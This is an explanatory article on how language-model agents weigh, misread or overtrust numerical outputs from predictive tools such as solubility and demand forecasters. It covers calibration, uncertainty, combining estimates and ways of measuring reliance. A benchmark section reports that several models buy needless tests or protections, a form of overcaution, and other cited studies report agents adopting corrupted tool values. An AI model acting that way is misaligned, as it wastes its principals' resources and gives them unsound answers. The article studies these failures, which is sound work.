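# How Language-Model Agents Use and Misuse the Numerical Predictions of Other Models

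## What a predictive model returns and what an agent does with it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network that produces text) to call other software, read the results, and act or answer based on them. The programs it calls are its tools. Many tools look up facts or run code, while others are predictive models, such as a hospital risk score, a demand forecast, or a network that estimates how a molecule will behave. A predictor is a trained model or simulator that an agent calls as a tool, and a tool return is whatever a tool sends back to the agent.

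A predictive model returns an estimate, and the language model in an agent has to judge what the estimate measures, how large its error usually is, and whether the current case resembles those the predictor was trained on. The agent may accept the estimate too readily, misread the confidence attached to it, or give reasons and draw conclusions that the estimate does not support.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides a scientific agent into a planner that splits up the task, a memory, an "action space" of tools the agent can call, and a verifier that checks intermediate results. Predictive models belong to the action space, along with simulators and laboratory instruments. The verifier is meant to catch errors, including bad predictions, but in mainstream frameworks a language model often does both the planning and the verifying, so the verifier may miss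 the same errors as the planner.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a chemist asks an agent whether a new compound, K, will dissolve in ethanol at 25 °C to at least 0.05 moles per litre. K and the agent's solubility predictor are fictitious, but the quantities follow FastSolv, a real predictor that Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, present. Chemists state solubility as log S, the base-10 logarithm of moles per litre, because values range over several orders of magnitude. For K the predictor returns:

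- a value: log S = −2.0, or 0.01 moles per litre
- a 90% prediction interval: −3.3 to −0.7, or 0.0005 to 0.2 moles per litre
- a note: the training data cover organic compounds of 100 to 500 grams per mole, at 275 to 350 kelvin

The chemist's target corresponds to log S = −1.3. The best estimate falls short of it by a factor of five, but the target is still inside the interval.

The agent first forms the input. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models emit a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Here the request holds K's structure as a text string, the solvent and the temperature. If the predictor expects kelvin and the agent sends 25 instead of 298, or if the agent sends the structure of K's salt instead of K's own, the predictor returns a plausible-looking number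 for the wrong temperature or compound.

FastSolv then turns both molecules into lists of numerical descriptors, appends the temperature, and passes everything through a neural network that outputs one number. The agent receives only the tool's description and the result, so anything it knows about the predictor's quality must come from those two texts or from the language model's general training.

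A wrapper, ordinary software between the predictor and the agent, turns the predictor's output into text. If it forwards only the −2.0, the agent cannot reconstruct the interval or the note. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, give the example of a diagnostic model whose output becomes a sentence naming the patient's disease, with the same wording whether the model's probability was 55% or 99%. Common standards allow such omissions. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting language models to tools, makes a formal description of a tool's output optional. In its weather example, the word "celsius" appears in that description, but the returned text gives 22.5 without a unit. The protocol has an error flag for failed calls and rejected inputs, but it defines no way to mark a successfully returned number as unreliable. Developers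 can add an ordinary field for this, but not all pass on even the information they already have. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of 22 tool servers, lists one that discards the scores its source supplies.

Next the agent reads the text and reasons from it. It can easily misread the units. If it takes −2.0 for a natural logarithm, K's solubility becomes 0.14 moles per litre instead of 0.01, and the reply to the chemist changes from "probably not" to "yes". This mistake is plausible because thermodynamic formulas for solubility use the natural logarithm, while solubility datasets use base 10. *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) needs both to define its prediction task. An agent can also read the unit correctly but overlook the interval, and then tell the chemist that K will not reach the target instead of that it probably will not.

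In its final answer, the agent may add things the predictor never supplied. For example, it might write, "K dissolves poorly because its rings stack tightly in the crystal." This explanation could well be true, but it didn't come from the tool, which returned only a value, a range and a note about training data.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy write the sequence as a product of probabilities, with x for the prompt, a for the call, z for the tool's output and y for the final answer:

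p(y, z, a | x) = p(a | x) · p(z | a) · p(y | z, x)

The language model determines the first and last factors and the predictor determines the middle one, so an excellent predictor does not guarantee a sound answer. The formula also assumes that, given z, the answer no longer depends on the call. Under that assumption, an agent that sent 25 kelvin could never notice the error. Real agents have a little more information, because the application sends the agent's request back with the result, but nothing forces the agent to reread the request.

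### What the numbers mean

The −2.0 is a point prediction, a single best value. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, here −3.3 to −0.7 with 90%. A predicted probability is the chance that an event happens. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that K's interval implies, 0.8, the chance that K reaches the target is about 19%.

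These statements are useful only if the predictor is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 compounds given a 19% chance of reaching the target, about 19 should reach it, and of 100 measured values, about 90 should fall inside their 90% intervals. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a predictor can return the same probability every time and be perfectly calibrated. If one compound in five reaches 0.05 moles per litre, a tool that returns 20% for every compound is calibrated but cannot help anyone choose between them. Calibration is also an average over cases. If a fifth of the compounds are unfamiliar, intervals that contain the true value for 95% of familiar compounds and 70% of unfamiliar ones contain it for exactly 90% overall.

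K's predictor is a surrogate model, a fast learned model that stands in for a slow calculation or experiment. A measurement might take a chemist two days and the network a tenth of a second, but the network adds error. The network behind FastSolv had a root-mean-square error (a typical error size that weights large misses heavily) of 0.22 log units on the database that supplied its training and validation data. On compounds absent from training, the error was 0.83 on one test set and 0.95 on another. It matters a great deal which figure a developer copies into the tool description, because with an error of 0.8, K has roughly one chance in five of reaching the target, while with 0.22, the same prediction of −2.0 would put that chance below one in a thousand.

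The tool return should therefore include the note on training data. The note describes the predictor's validity range, which is the inputs and conditions for which it has been shown to work. For K's predictor, the range is 100 to 500 grams per mole and 275 to 350 kelvin, so a compound of 900 grams per mole falls outside it. *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models* (2023) determined such ranges for solubility predictors and showed that accuracy improved as out-of-range molecules were removed from the evaluation set.

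### Noise in the outcome and gaps in knowledge

An interval can be wide because the outcome itself is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the predictor has learned too little about compounds like K (epistemic uncertainty). Attia and colleagues review evidence of such noise in solubility data. Laboratories that measure the same compound in water at the same temperature commonly differ by 0.5 to 1 log unit, a factor of 3 to 10. In one exercise with 12 laboratories and standardised materials, differences in data analysis alone could produce a standard deviation of 0.74.

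Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with the law of total variance. With θ for the predictor's parameters, about which the training data leave some doubt,

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The noise variance is the scatter in outcomes that would remain even with the right parameters. The knowledge variance measures how far apart the predictions of different plausible parameters lie. For compound K, these are 0.36 and 0.28, which add up to 0.64 and give the standard deviation of 0.8 used for the interval. Training on more compounds similar to K would reduce the knowledge variance but not the noise variance.

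Noise therefore sets a minimum error for any predictor. Ramani and colleagues state that the expected squared error, scored against noisy measurements, cannot fall below the variance of those measurements for the same input. They put the minimum error for large mixed solubility datasets at 0.6 to 0.8 log units, and treat lower published errors as a sign of flawed data curation or of test answers leaking into training. The figure is an upper estimate because it comes from disagreement between laboratories, and repeat measurements within one laboratory usually agree better. The minimum also depends on the predictor's inputs. Much of the disagreement arises because chemists isolate different solid forms of the same compound, so a predictor that took the solid form as an input could in principle account for part of what now counts as noise.

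Predictors compute uncertainty in different ways, and the resulting figures do not all cover the same thing. Some networks output a variance along with the value. Their training penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, which pushes the variance up, and also penalizes the variance itself, which keeps the network from predicting high variance everywhere. *OSCAgent* (2026), an agent system that designs molecules for organic solar cells, uses a predictor of this kind and feeds the variance back to its language models to reduce overreliance on noisy estimates. *EnSol* (2026), a newer solubility predictor, returns a whole distribution.

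FastSolv instead averages four networks, each trained on a different random selection of the data, and reports the standard deviation of their predictions. If these were −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9 for K, the reported uncertainty would be below 0.1, about a tenth of the typical error on new compounds. This figure measures how much the networks disagree, and an agent that presents it as the margin of error for K's solubility has misread it. Predictions can agree closely for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When FastSolv's architecture and a very different one were trained on the same database, their predictions correlated with each other at 0.81 on one test set, but with the measurements at only about 0.65. Attia and colleagues plausibly attribute the plateau in accuracy to noisy test data. Even so, agreement between two such predictors is a poor guide to how close their predictions will be to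 the next measurement.

### A number for every input

A trained network is a function that returns a value for any input in the right format. It returns a refusal or a warning only if a developer builds in a check, such as one that measures how far a new molecule is from the training data. FastSolv still returns a number for a request at 400 kelvin, although its developers deliberately made its solubility predictions level off above about 350 kelvin, near the boiling point of many common solvents. An agent that doesn't know this may wrongly treat the levelling-off as a property of the compound.

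Haußmann and colleagues note that whether the reported uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs depends on the method, because most methods are calibrated only for new cases from the same source as the training data. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) examined groups of networks that predict the energies and forces between atoms, and found that their reported uncertainty sometimes levelled off or fell as the input moved far beyond the training data. One suggested explanation is that a common building block of these networks has a bounded output, which saturates far from the data and makes the networks less sensitive to the input.

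Predictions can also be far off for familiar kinds of molecules. FastSolv's errors for anthraquinone in three solvents ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 log units, compared with about 0.5 for two close chemical relatives. It still ranked the three solvents correctly, so the same predictions could help an agent choose the best solvent but mislead one asked how much anthraquinone would dissolve.

### Overtrust, undertrust and faithful use

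Overtrust means relying on a prediction more than its reliability and the agent's other evidence justify. The agent overtrusts the prediction if it reports 0.01 moles per litre when the chemist's message includes a careful measurement of 0.2, or if it rules out ethanol based on the −2.0 alone. Undertrust means relying on a prediction less than they justify, as when the agent ignores the tool return and answers from a general impression that ethanol dissolves most organic compounds. Ungrounded reasoning means making claims about a prediction, its causes or its consequences that neither the tool return nor other evidence supports, such as the claim about stacked rings above.

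An agent that uses a prediction faithfully keeps its value, units, uncertainty and limits intact. For K, it might report a best estimate of 0.01 moles per litre, a 90% interval from 0.0005 to 0.2, and a chance of about one in five of reaching 0.05. It would add that K lies within the range of the training data and that a measurement would resolve the uncertainty.

These ideas come from research on people who use automation. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (overreliance) from disuse, and *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defined overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. The term "automation bias" comes from a research programme by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In one experiment from that programme, which Skitka reports in *Automation*, students followed a monitoring aid's wrong directives an average of 3.92 times out of 6, although they knew that the gauges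 contradicting it were always accurate.

A single outcome rarely shows which of these an agent has done. Even when an agent faithfully reports calibrated 90% intervals, about one true value in ten will fall outside them, and an agent that accepts every number from a good predictor without checking will mostly be right.

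## How much an agent should rely on a prediction

Judging whether an agent relies too much on a prediction requires a standard for the right amount of reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which studies people who receive recommendations from AI systems, uses the payoff that a rational decision-maker would expect in the same task. It defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the recommendation, and separates two sources of loss: following recommendations too often or too seldom, and failing to tell good ones from bad ones. As an example of the second, if a predictor is right in 80% of cases, an agent that accepts 80% of its predictions at random will accept about 80% of the wrong ones.

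An adoption rate is how often an agent's final answer carries a tool's wrong value, and an override rate is the same measure on items that the agent gets right without the tool. Both need to be compared with a standard for how much the agent should have relied on the tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured a mean adoption rate of 68.0% for corrupted web search results, but how much of that is overtrust depends on what reasons the agents had to doubt the results.

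### Two independent estimates

Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop. From past sales it estimates that the shop will sell 40 units next week, with a standard deviation of 20. It then calls a demand forecast, which returns 70 with a standard deviation of 10. Assume that neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If the agent gives the forecast weight w and its own estimate weight 1 − w, the error variance of the average is

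V(w) = w² · 10² + (1 − w)² · 20²

The variance is smallest where its derivative is zero, so 200w = 800(1 − w) and w = 0.8. The agent should expect 0.8 · 70 + 0.2 · 40 = 64 units. In general, with σₚ for the predictor's standard deviation and σₐ for the agent's,

w = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₐ²)

Statisticians call 1/σ² the precision of an estimate, and they call this rule precision weighting. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 8.9, smaller than either estimate's. If the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same answer.

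Now suppose there is a street festival next week, the forecast's training data contain no festivals, and its true error is 40. The right weight falls to 0.2 and the right answer to 46. An agent that goes by the stated error still answers 64, and is overtrusting the forecast even if the shop happens to sell exactly 64 units. The standard deviation of its error depends on the weight it chose:

| Weight on the forecast | Error if the forecast's true error is 10 | Error if it is 40 |
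|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that gives the forecast a weight of 0.8 does better than one that ignores it only if the forecast's true error is below about 24.5.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes an old finding in economics, the "forecast combination puzzle": simple averages of forecasts repeatedly beat combinations with theoretically optimal weights. In the shop, a simple average (the middle row) loses little accuracy when the stated error is right and avoids most of the loss when it is wrong. It is a sensible fallback for an agent that cannot tell which of two sources is better, though in the festival week it is slightly worse than the agent's own estimate.

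The weights do not depend on how far apart the two estimates are, so if the forecast were 700, the formula would simply give 568. But with the stated errors, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 22, which makes a gap of 660 practically impossible, though a gap of 30 is ordinary. If the gap is 660, something in the set-up must be wrong, perhaps a unit or the stated error, and the agent should look for the mistake before averaging.

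*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested whether language models weight sources this way. Nine models estimated lengths, positions and distances from a text description, an image or both. The paper compared each model's answers from both sources with a precision-weighted average of its answers from each source alone. On a task about distances in a maze, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect from the text and much worse from the image, but when it had both it gave the image too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, did better than the weighted average. These 2025 models mostly answered without extended reasoning, and neither source was a predictor. Still, the GPT-5 Mini result is a warning that a model can do very well with a good source alone but rely too much on a poor one when it has both.

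### Estimates that share errors

The agent and the predictor may have learned from the same data, or the agent may have formed its "own" estimate after seeing the forecast. Their errors then correlate. With ρ for the correlation, the best weight on the predictor becomes

w = (σₐ² − ρσₐσₚ) / (σₐ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₐσₚ)

This is the two-source case of a formula that the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces to Bates and Granger's work of 1969. In the shop, a correlation of 0.5 gives w = 1, so the agent's own estimate adds nothing and it should answer 70. A correlation of 0.8 gives w = 1.33 and an answer of 80, which is above both estimates. The answer falls outside their range because a shared error pushes both estimates in the same direction and the less precise one further, so the truth probably lies beyond the forecast, on the side away from the agent's estimate. Few agents could know the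 correlation ρ well enough to extrapolate like that.

Ignoring shared errors probably distorts the agent's stated confidence more than its answer. At a correlation of 0.5, the agent that wrongly assumes independence answers 64 and reports a standard deviation of 8.9. The true standard deviation of that answer is 10.6, not much worse than the best possible 10. The gap between the reported and true values grows with the number of sources. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally good predictors whose errors all correlate at ρ, the equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Four predictors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the equivalent number above two. An agent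 that queries ten networks with the same training data and counts their agreement as ten confirmations is badly overconfident.

Errors that an agent shares with the source of a prediction are also the hardest for it to catch. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recorded the wrong answers that models gave most often to arithmetic problems, then presented those answers to the same models as if they came from a calculator or a user. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own characteristic error in 65% of trials and comparable wrong values in 6%. Even a perfectly rational agent would more readily accept a value it already found plausible. But when the source tends to make the same error, its agreement with the agent only looks like independent support.

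### When the tool returns a label

An agent can't average a label with its own estimate, but it can use Bayes' rule to update its odds. Suppose a classifier that is right for 90% of faulty machine parts and 90% of sound ones reports that a part is faulty. That report multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Whether the agent should change its answer depends on what it believed before. If it thought a fault was 40% likely, it should now think it 86% likely and change its answer. If it had good evidence for only a 5% chance, it should move to 32% and keep its answer.

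This rule gives the agent's prior log-odds a weight of exactly one. Kawada and Kellis estimated that nine models gave theirs weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. These lower weights may be justified, because a model whose own probabilities are overconfident should discount them. But the weight on the prior also depended on the source of the other value, which is harder to justify. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when the value came in a user's sentence and 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool returned it. A value from a more reliable source should count as stronger evidence, but the source's reliability is no reason for the model to discount its own prior more heavily.

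They also derive how reliable a tool must be before consulting it helps. With G for the agent's accuracy alone, P⁺ for its accuracy after a correct tool value and P⁻ for its accuracy after a wrong one, the minimum reliability is

r = (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

In one comparison, the model's accuracy was 76% without a tool value and 22% after a wrong value close to the truth. If a correct value always led to a correct answer, the tool would have to be right at least 69% of the time to avoid lowering the model's accuracy. The minimum is far lower on problems that the model can hardly solve alone, so a tool's accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether an agent should consult it.

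Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, propose a stricter threshold. They model the revised log-odds of the correct answer as a compromise between the model's belief before the tool call and the belief that the tool-assisted reasoning would produce. If the earlier belief favors the correct answer more strongly than the tool-assisted belief is expected to, any compromise is expected to lower those log-odds, so the tool should get no influence. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, even a mediocre tool should get some weight if its errors are independent. The results differ because Zhao and colleagues' formula replaces part of the old belief instead of adding evidence to it, which may well describe an agent that rewrites its answer after reading a result.

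The data from Zhao and colleagues fit the threshold. With Python and Wikipedia as tools, Qwen3-Coder-30B went from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.2% of cases where its prior belief was the stronger, and in 0.5% of the others. Some of this difference is inevitable, because only an answer that starts out right can turn wrong. When they shuffled the belief changes among comparable questions, about 10% of the strong-belief cases still fell below even odds on the correct answer, compared with 15% in the real data, and this excess supports their account. But an agent cannot apply the rule directly, because computing the log-odds requires knowing which answer is correct.

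### When a check is worth its price

Before deciding, an agent can often gather more evidence by running a second model or requesting a measurement. The expected value of information is the expected loss from the best decision without this check, minus the expected loss from the best decision with it, not counting the resources the check uses. The agent should check only if the information is worth more than those resources.

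The fictitious compound K has a 19% chance of dissolving well enough in ethanol. Suppose the chemist can run a reaction in ethanol, which wastes $1,000 if K does not dissolve, or spend $300 on a solvent that is certain to work. Ethanol has an expected cost of 0.81 · $1,000 = $810, so without more information she should buy the solvent. A conclusive measurement would let her use ethanol in 19% of cases and buy the solvent in the other 81%, for an expected cost of 0.81 · $300 = $243. The measurement is therefore worth $300 − $243 = $57. If it costs $200, the agent should advise against it, even though the prediction is very uncertain.

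The calculation depends on a realistic estimate of the predictor's error. The error measured on the predictor's own database, 0.22 log units, is too low. Using it makes K seem almost certain to fail and the measurement appear to be worth less than 30 cents. An agent that overestimates the predictor's precision therefore also underestimates the value of checking the prediction.

An informative check is worthless if none of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose a second, independent predictor is right 80% of the time, whether or not K dissolves. If it predicts that K dissolves, the chance of that rises from 19% to 48%. But ethanol is the cheaper choice only above 70%, so the chemist buys the solvent whatever the second predictor returns, and the check's expected value is zero.

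Checks can also be wrong more often than their users expect. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, wrote 100 plans for a block-stacking puzzle and then judged them. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Checking all 100 plans would therefore stop seven invalid plans and lose one valid one. If a robot's attempt at an invalid plan costs $10 and a lost valid plan costs $5, each check is worth an average of 65 cents. A developer who assumed the checker was perfect would value each check at $4.50.

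The decision whether to call a predictor has the same form. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a call is justified only if the gain in the probability of a correct answer, multiplied by the value of a correct answer, exceeds the extra cost of the call. An agent choosing among several tools, which is called routing, compares the same quantities for each tool.

### Combining the tool's uncertainty with the language model's

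All these rules need some measure of how uncertain the predictor is, and whoever receives the final answer needs one for the whole system. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy build theirs from entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Starting from their product of probabilities for the prompt x, the call a, the tool's output z and the answer y, they derive

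H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − R

The first three terms are the uncertainty in the call, in the tool's output, and in the answer once the tool has responded. R is whatever uncertainty about the call and the output remains once the answer is known, and it is very hard to compute. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose an approximation for cases where the answer depends almost entirely on the tool and the prompt contains everything needed for the call:

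H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

The example of the diagnostic model shows why the second term matters. The language model may repeat the diagnosis with complete confidence whether its probability was 55% or 99%, so the first term is zero in both cases. The second term, the diagnostic model's entropy, is 0.99 bits at 55% and 0.08 bits at 99%, so the total is higher for the less certain diagnosis.

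Tests of the approximation used questions about iris flowers and diabetes patients, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score was the chance that a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Most of the useful signal came from the tool. For Llama 3 on the flower questions, the tool's entropy alone scored 0.81, the language model's uncertainty alone 0.62 and the combined measure 0.85. For Mistral on the diabetes questions, the tool's entropy and the combined measure both scored 0.78.

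That result depends heavily on the tool's uncertainty being known, an assumption Lymperopoulos and Sarathy state openly. Their classifier was a lookup table with added randomness, which guessed on half the items and strongly favoured the right class on the rest, so its entropy showed exactly when it was guessing. A trained predictor that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input would have low entropy and make the whole system look reliable. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, list the uncertainty of what users and tools send back among the main unsolved problems for agents. They tried using the agent's own language model to score how surprising a simulated user's messages were, and its scores deviated markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. There is little reason to expect the agent's model to estimate a solubility network's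 uncertainty any better.

The combined entropy also doesn't improve the answer. A person can use it to judge when to distrust the system, but the agent still has to decide what to do with the prediction.

### A benchmark with a computable best policy

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests that decision directly with a benchmark of 324 scenarios, each with three consecutive decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The partners are characters in a text, and the rules specify their possible states and success rates. Chu and Huang can therefore find the best choice at every point by working through all possible continuations and calculating the expected total cost of each option. None of the partners is a trained predictor, so the results apply to predictions only by analogy.

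In one scenario, an agent needs a job of type X done, then one of type Y, then another X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at X. If it is, it succeeds at an X job 90% of the time, and otherwise 30%. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability at X. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%, and the possible change then lowers it to 72.5%. Delegating the last job then has an expected loss of 3.18, less than the backup's fee of 3.50. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected loss of delegating the last one is 5.88, so the backup is better. The result of the Y job does not affect the last decision.

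OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% to 81.5%. In 74 of the scenarios the first decision was whether to pay for a test of a partner, which was a waste in 32 and worthwhile in 42:

| Model | Optimal at all three stages | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
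| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have lowered any later cost, so they would have been useless even if they were free, like the second predictor for compound K. In another case, every model except Sol paid 0.30 for a test that reduced expected losses by 0.046.

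Excessive caution alone does not explain how these models behave. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move was to accept a slightly higher immediate cost to see how well a partner worked, but Sonnet did so only once. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could buy similar information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it every time. An agent with a predictor faces a similar choice when it can try the predictor on a case whose outcome it will soon see.

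An agent that reacts sensibly to evidence may still rely too much or too little on a prediction. In 36 pairs of partner histories, Sonnet changed its choice exactly when the evidence called for it, but both choices were optimal in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the standard contract was best after a success and a performance contract was best after a failure. Sonnet bought the performance contract after the success and an even more expensive guarantee after the failure.

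Supplying the correct probabilities did not reliably remove these errors, because the models still had to weigh the probabilities against the costs. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states. Haiku corrected six decisions but introduced five errors, Luna corrected four and introduced three, and Sol introduced one. Qwen went from 12 fully optimal scenarios to 20, but mostly because more of its replies were valid. Only two of its decisions improved among those with valid replies both with and without the probabilities. Across all seven models, 396 decisions had valid replies in both conditions, of which 18 improved and 10 got worse. Each model ran each scenario only once, so some of these changes may be chance.

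## How faithful use of a prediction is tested

Chu and Huang wrote the rules of each scenario, so they could calculate the best decision. Nobody can do this when the prediction is a hospital risk score or a demand forecast. Researchers instead change one thing that the agent receives, such as the returned value or its stated confidence, and check whether and how the agent's answer changes. Several common measures can wrongly suggest that a sensible agent relies too readily on predictions or that a useless agent is careful.

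### Replacing a correct return with a wrong one

In the most direct design, researchers intercept a tool return and replace the correct value with a wrong one. The task and instructions stay the same, so a change in the final answer comes from the wrong value or from chance. Yang and colleagues did this with a code executor. They multiplied or divided every printed number by a random factor, up to 2 in a mild condition and up to 101 in a severe one, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. The adoption and override rates summarise the outcome:

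adoption rate = final answers that carry the wrong value / items on which the agent received a wrong value

override rate = the same ratio, counting only items that the agent answers correctly without the tool

Adopting a wrong value is reasonable when the predictor is usually right and the agent cannot check the value. Yang and colleagues therefore do not count adoption alone as overreliance. Researchers who study people often judge reliance by its outcome instead. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, so even a perfectly rational agent overrelies whenever it accepts a wrong prediction from a usually accurate predictor.

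The override rate is better evidence, because the agent could have answered correctly by itself. But it may not have had good reason to be confident, and some of its correct answers were lucky. Yang and colleagues count an item as known if the agent answers it correctly in at least two of three runs without the tool. An item that the agent gets right 60% of the time has a 65% chance of passing that test, so some "overridden" answers would have been wrong even without the tool.

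Injected errors may also differ from the errors a predictor makes in practice. Kawada and Kellis found that a model accepts its own characteristic mistakes far more readily than comparable wrong values, which suggests that tests using random corruption can understate how readily a model accepts real errors.

### The measures on 100 machine parts

Suppose an agent sorts 100 machine parts into sound and faulty. For each part, a predictor gives the agent a fault probability, and anything above 50% counts as "faulty". The predictor misclassifies 20 parts, and nobody alters its outputs to add errors. In separate runs without the predictor, the agent classifies 70 parts correctly.

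| Predictor | Agent alone | Parts | Final answer matches predictor | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| right | wrong | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| wrong | right | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 93 | 81 |

The predictor is wrong on 20 parts, and the agent repeats 16 of those errors, so the adoption rate is 16/20 = 80%. Without the prediction, the agent gets 14 of those 20 parts right. When given the prediction, it repeats the predictor's error on 10 of those 14, so the override rate is 10/14 = 71%.

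Two further measures come from Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, who gave an agent a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph. They compared the agent with the raw predictor, and with the best choice available for each item:

agreement = items on which the agent's answer equals the predictor's / all items

oracle gap = accuracy of the best available choice per item − the agent's accuracy

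Agreement here is 93%. If the choices are the predictor's answer, the agent's unaided answer and its final answer, at least one is right on 94 parts, so the oracle gap is 94 − 81 = 13 points. The agent loses ten of these points by following wrong predictions and three by rejecting right ones.

Much of the 93% agreement would occur even if the agent never read the predictor's output, because the two would still agree on 62 parts, the 56 that both get right and the 6 that both get wrong. Only the other 38 parts, where they initially disagree, show whether the agent defers to the predictor. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people, therefore uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. For this agent it is 31/38 = 82%. The study also separates disagreements by who was right. The agent switches in 21 of the 24 cases where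 the predictor is right (relative AI reliance, 88%) and keeps its own answer in 4 of the 14 where its own answer is right (relative self-reliance, 29%). An agent that switched at random in 82% of disagreements would be expected to score 82% and 18%, so this one shows at most a little judgement about when to switch.

Low agreement with a prediction does not prove that the agent used judgement either. The smallest model that Wang and Vemuri tested rarely managed to call the network, and their software recorded a default class whenever it could not read an answer.

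The oracle gap is an upper limit on what better judgement could gain, and this limit is usually too high to reach. The oracle always picks a correct choice when there is one, whereas Wang and Vemuri's own selectors could recover at most about a third of the gap. Adding random choices also widens the gap. A coin flip on each part would be right on about three of the six parts that every existing choice got wrong, raising the oracle's accuracy from 94% to 97% without giving the agent any useful information. It is more realistic to compare the agent with the simple policies of always following the predictor, which scores 80%, and never following it, which scores 70%.

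If the team had tested only the 20 parts that the predictor got wrong, an agent that rejects every prediction would have looked ideal. Its override rate on those parts is zero, but its accuracy on the full set drops from 81% to 70%.

These percentages suit answers that are either right or wrong. When an agent revises a quantity, it may end up between its own estimate and the prediction. The usual measure is then the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

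weight of advice = (final answer − own estimate) / (prediction − own estimate)

In the shop example, the agent's own estimate is 40 and the forecast is 70, so a final answer of 64 gives a ratio of 24/30 = 0.8. This is the optimal weight if the forecast's stated error is right. The ratio becomes erratic when the two estimates are nearly equal, so *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where they differ by less than five units and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The upper limit is a problem when studying agents because it hides answers that overshoot the prediction.

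### Comparing answers with and without the tool

An agent may do better with a predictor than without one for reasons other than the predictions, because adding a tool also adds instructions, a call format and a decision about whether to call it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, used two controls to separate these factors. In one, placebo tools always returned "no information". In the other, the prompt already contained the tool's report.

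On questions about molecules, the model Phi-4 was right 57% of the time by reasoning alone, 75% with the tools, 51% with the placebo and 98% with the report in the prompt. Phi-4 therefore used the information well when it was in the prompt, but often failed to request it. Comparing only the 57% and 75% scores would not reveal that failure. On questions about financial tables, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55% to 22% with working tools and to 19% with the placebo, which means that most of the drop came from the tool procedure. All these tools were exact programs. To run the same test with a fallible predictor, the report in the prompt would have to be wrong as often as the predictor is.

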